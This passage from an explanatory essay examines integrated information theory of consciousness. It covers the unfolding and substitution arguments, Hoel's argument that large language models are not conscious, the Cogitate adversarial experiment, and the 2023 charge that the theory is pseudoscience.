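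These two circuits have the same number of bits and pass through the same number of states, so a supporter cannot explain their different phi values by efficiency, even though loop-free systems often need more parts than looped ones. In *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, Hanson and Walker (2019) argued from a similar example that phi depends on an arbitrary choice of labels. Supporters can answer that the labels stand for physical states of the hardware, so changing them changes the wiring, which is what the theory is about.

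### The unfolding argument

The tollbooth illustrates an argument that Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) had set out in *The Unfolding Argument*. In a network with loops, a unit's output can come back to it later. We can remove the loops for a task of fixed length by making a separate copy of the network for each time step and connecting each copy to the next. This "unfolded" network is usually much larger, but it gives the same outputs. The argument has four premises:

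1. Experiments on consciousness rely on physical measurements, and ultimately on what people report.
2. For every system with loops, there is a loop-free system that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
3. No experiment can distinguish these two systems without looking inside them.
4. Experimenters cannot assume that a particular kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the link between the two is what they are trying to discover.

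If supporters of integrated information theory accept that a loop-free system can be conscious, their theory is false. If they insist that it cannot, no experiment can support them, and Doerig and colleagues conclude that in that case the theory is outside science.

In one thought experiment, surgeons replace the part of someone's brain that processes sound with a loop-free implant that sends the same signals to the rest of the brain. The patient still says that the rain sounds like music. According to the theory, the patient's experience of sound has changed or disappeared, but neither the patient's words nor any hearing test would show it.

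Engineers could also do the reverse by adding a device with very high phi to a loop-free network, along with parts that cancel the device's effect on the output. The network would behave as before, but its phi could be as high as they liked. With the right device, the network could output a report of seeing a cat while the theory implied that it was smelling ham.

It is easier to accept that an unfolded network could exist than that a zombie could, because the unfolded network differs physically from the original and engineers can build small examples. The unfolding argument does not apply to theories that identify consciousness with what a system does, because unfolding a system does not change what it does.

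### What looking inside can settle

The theory's supporters accept that such pairs exist. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes networks that behave identically but have different amounts of large phi, and concludes that they differ in what they are. *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), by the blogger selfawarepatterns, summarises a published defence of the theory. The defence argues that Doerig and colleagues assume from the start that only behaviour and function matter, and that we may also use what we know about a system's internal structure to judge whether it is conscious.

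The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute. Scientists often discover a connection in cases they can check and then apply it to cases they can't. Neuroscientists could identify the brain structures that accompany experience in people whose reports we trust, and then look for those structures elsewhere.

Recording the systems' internal activity can tell them apart. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, studied a looped network of four units with a phi of 0.28 bits and a loop-free chain with a phi of zero. When the networks respond, their outputs follow the same probabilities, so recording inputs and outputs at that moment gives no evidence about which is which. Recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the correct network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four.

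Phi is hard to measure precisely. If one unit in a four-unit system goes unrecorded, the same data can fit values of phi from 0 to 1.13 bits. Researchers have also found a network in which an arbitrarily small change to one unit lowers phi from 1.13 to 0.33 bits.

Even a perfect measurement of phi would not show that phi is consciousness. If phi rose and fell with consciousness in every person tested, Doerig and colleagues would have another explanation for the correlation. Loops usually let a brain do more with fewer neurons, so a brain that has to fit inside a skull will have high phi when it is awake, whether or not phi is consciousness. Both explanations predict the same results in people, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. They differ about cases like the loop-free implant, where the two sides dispute whether the patient's report is good evidence.

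In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) add that the theory makes consciousness an epiphenomenon. People would give the same reports whatever they experienced, so the theory's supporters could not trust even the reports they based their six properties on.

This goes too far. If an experience is a physical structure in the brain, it can cause a report that another structure could also have caused. A petrol engine, for example, moves a car even though an electric motor could have moved it in the same way. But we cannot tell from a report alone which structure produced it, just as we cannot tell what kind of engine a car has from its speed.

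### The dilemma for other theories

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, extended the problem to most theories of consciousness. They describe a test as a comparison between two judgements about what someone is experiencing. One is a prediction, which researchers derive by applying the theory to internal data, such as a brain scan. The other is an inference from what the person says or does. If the two disagree and the inference is right, the theory is false.

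Suppose a system's internal data can vary while its report stays the same. Someone reports seeing a cat, and the theory, applied to a scan, also predicts an experience of a cat. We then substitute a system that makes the same report but whose internal data lead the theory to predict a different experience. We still infer from the report that the substitute sees a cat, so the theory is wrong about it. Kleiner and Hoel proved that if internal data and reports are fully independent, and the theory does not make the same prediction for everything, such a mismatch exists for every possible report. In that case, either the theory is false or every inference from a report is mistaken.

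A theorist can prevent a theory's predictions about consciousness from conflicting with what experimenters infer from subjects' reports by tying the predictions to those reports. Behaviourists, for example, may define being conscious as behaving in certain ways. The prediction and the inference then depend on the same behaviour, so no experiment could make them disagree. Kleiner and Hoel proved that a theory of this kind is either already false or impossible to falsify.

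Physicists can test a theory of temperature by calculating a gas's temperature from the motion of its molecules and comparing the result with a thermometer reading. Researchers have no such independent measure of experience, because brain scans and people's reports of their experience are both products of brain activity.

*No Substitute for Functionalism* (2020) objects that changing a system's interior does not always change what a theory predicts. The proof needs substitutions that do change the prediction, and these may not exist for a theory based only on function. Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, answers that for anything a computer can calculate, there is a shortest program that does it. If a theory makes different predictions for this program and the original, the substitution argument applies to it. If its predictions are always the same for both,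 the original program's details do not matter, and the prediction depends only on inputs and outputs.

Another response to the proof is to weigh a report by what produced it. Kleiner and Hoel reject the extreme version, in which only human reports count, because an animal's pain behaviour would then be no evidence of pain. But we can trust reports to different degrees. A recording of someone saying "I am in pain" is poor evidence that the loudspeaker is in pain, because we know how recordings work. If we trust an unfolded network's reports less than a person's, the same words no longer support the same inference, and the proof does not apply. This is reasonable, but no experiment determines how much less we should trust them.

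Hoel applies the dilemma to language models such as the original GPT-4. We could in principle replace such a model with a simpler network, and then with a lookup table that lists a response to every input. A theory on which the model is conscious but the table is not makes different predictions for identical behaviour, while one on which both are conscious must rely on behaviour alone. Hoel concludes that these models are not conscious. He thinks the argument may not apply to people, because they keep learning and so a fixed table cannot replace them.

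julianrdcosta, in *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, objects that nobody could build the table. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word pieces, a table covering every input of just 100 of them would need about 10⁴⁷⁰ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A more basic objection is that a claim can be untestable and still true. Hoel acknowledges assuming that a testable, informative theory of consciousness exists. Without that assumption, the argument shows at most that no such theory could count these models as conscious.

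### An experiment designed by rivals

While this debate continued, supporters of integrated information theory agreed to a direct test against global neuronal workspace theory. According to workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain amplifies information about it in a sudden burst and broadcasts it widely, especially through the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain. Supporters of integrated information theory expect consciousness to depend mainly on areas at the back.

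Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published in Nature. The team, the Cogitate Consortium, included leading supporters of both theories. Everyone agreed in advance what would count as a failure, and researchers who favoured neither theory collected and analysed the data.

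The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each picture appeared for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and participants watched for a few particular targets. The team scanned 120 people with functional MRI, which shows where the brain is active, and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which uses sensors outside the head to track rapid changes in brain activity. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

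| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold information about the picture? | At the back, with nothing added by the front | The front must hold it too | Both areas distinguished faces from objects, but only the back clearly showed which way a face was turned |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the experience | Short bursts when the picture appears and disappears | Some areas at the back stayed active throughout; the front responded when pictures appeared but not when they disappeared |
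| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the experience lasts | The front and the back, briefly | The agreed measure supported neither theory |

The most direct failure for integrated information theory was the absence of lasting synchronisation at the back of the brain. Its supporters can reasonably object that coverage was thin, with only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The theory passed the agreed test of duration, but only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back stayed active as long as the picture was visible. Information about which way a face was turned also faded after half a second, even when the face stayed on the screen.

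Workspace theory's failed prediction is harder to blame on the equipment. None of the 655 electrodes at the front of the brain showed the predicted bursts both when a picture appeared and when it disappeared. Yet many of them responded when it appeared, and electrodes in visual areas detected its disappearance. People plainly noticed that the picture had gone, and workspace theory should explain how.

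Neither side gave up its theory, because the experiment tested auxiliary hypotheses about where and when the relevant brain activity occurs. The researchers did not calculate phi. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that theorists could change the proposed brain areas and keep the mathematical core. Their paper gives no verdict and invites readers to weigh the evidence. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that supporters of workspace theory have since published their reading of the data, and describes the experiment as exposing problems with the measurements more than with the theories.

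The results should still lower confidence in both theories, since their supporters had agreed that these predictions mattered. The successes are weaker evidence, because many theories imply that the back of the brain holds visual details, and the team had decided beforehand that this prediction was not critical for integrated information theory.

Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, including Tononi, plan further tests in monkeys and mice (*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, 2026). Animal experiments can record individual neurons, which the human study did not do, but the animals cannot describe what they experience. Ferrante and colleagues also called for a formal way to weigh results like theirs, and *No Support Beyond Reach* (2026) develops an index for comparing theories through such tests.

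### The charge of pseudoscience

The team presented early results in June 2023, and some news coverage described integrated information theory as a leading theory that had passed a test. That September, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience. They argued that the experiments had tested only secondary ideas that other theories share, and that the theory should be called pseudoscience until it was testable as a whole.

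In March 2025 Nature Neuroscience published an article by many of the critics, *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, along with a reply by Tononi and colleagues. The reply described the dispute as a clash between an approach that starts from experience and one that treats consciousness as a kind of information processing. In a third article, Àlex Gómez-Marín and Anil Seth urged the field to move beyond such labels.

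Some objections concern what the theory implies. Barrett and colleagues, who include Seth, explain that it divides all matter into conscious systems, most of them with almost no experience. Critics find this implausible and worry that people will assign moral rights too widely. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a grid of inactive logic gates can have arbitrarily high phi if it is large enough. Barrett and colleagues answer that the grid's experience would be very simple, like an empty space in which nothing happens. This reply makes the result less absurd but implies that phi is a poor measure of how rich an experience is.

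Strange implications do not make a theory pseudoscience, and neither does the failure of a prediction that its supporters announced in advance. Larry Laudan advised asking how well founded a belief is instead of whether it is scientific. His question is more useful for integrated information theory, because some of the theory's claims have much better support than others. Barrett and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which integrated brain activity accompanies and helps explain consciousness in certain situations, from a strong version, in which consciousness in every physical system is identical to the structure that the theory describes.

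Experiments can test the weak version. If the brain's response to a magnetic pulse had been as complex in deep sleep as when awake, that would have counted against the weak version, and the actual results give it some support. The critics are right that these results give much less support to the strong version, which also covers tollbooths and unfolded networks. Its supporters would first have to fix the formula so that it gives an answer for a real brain, and Barrett and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can.
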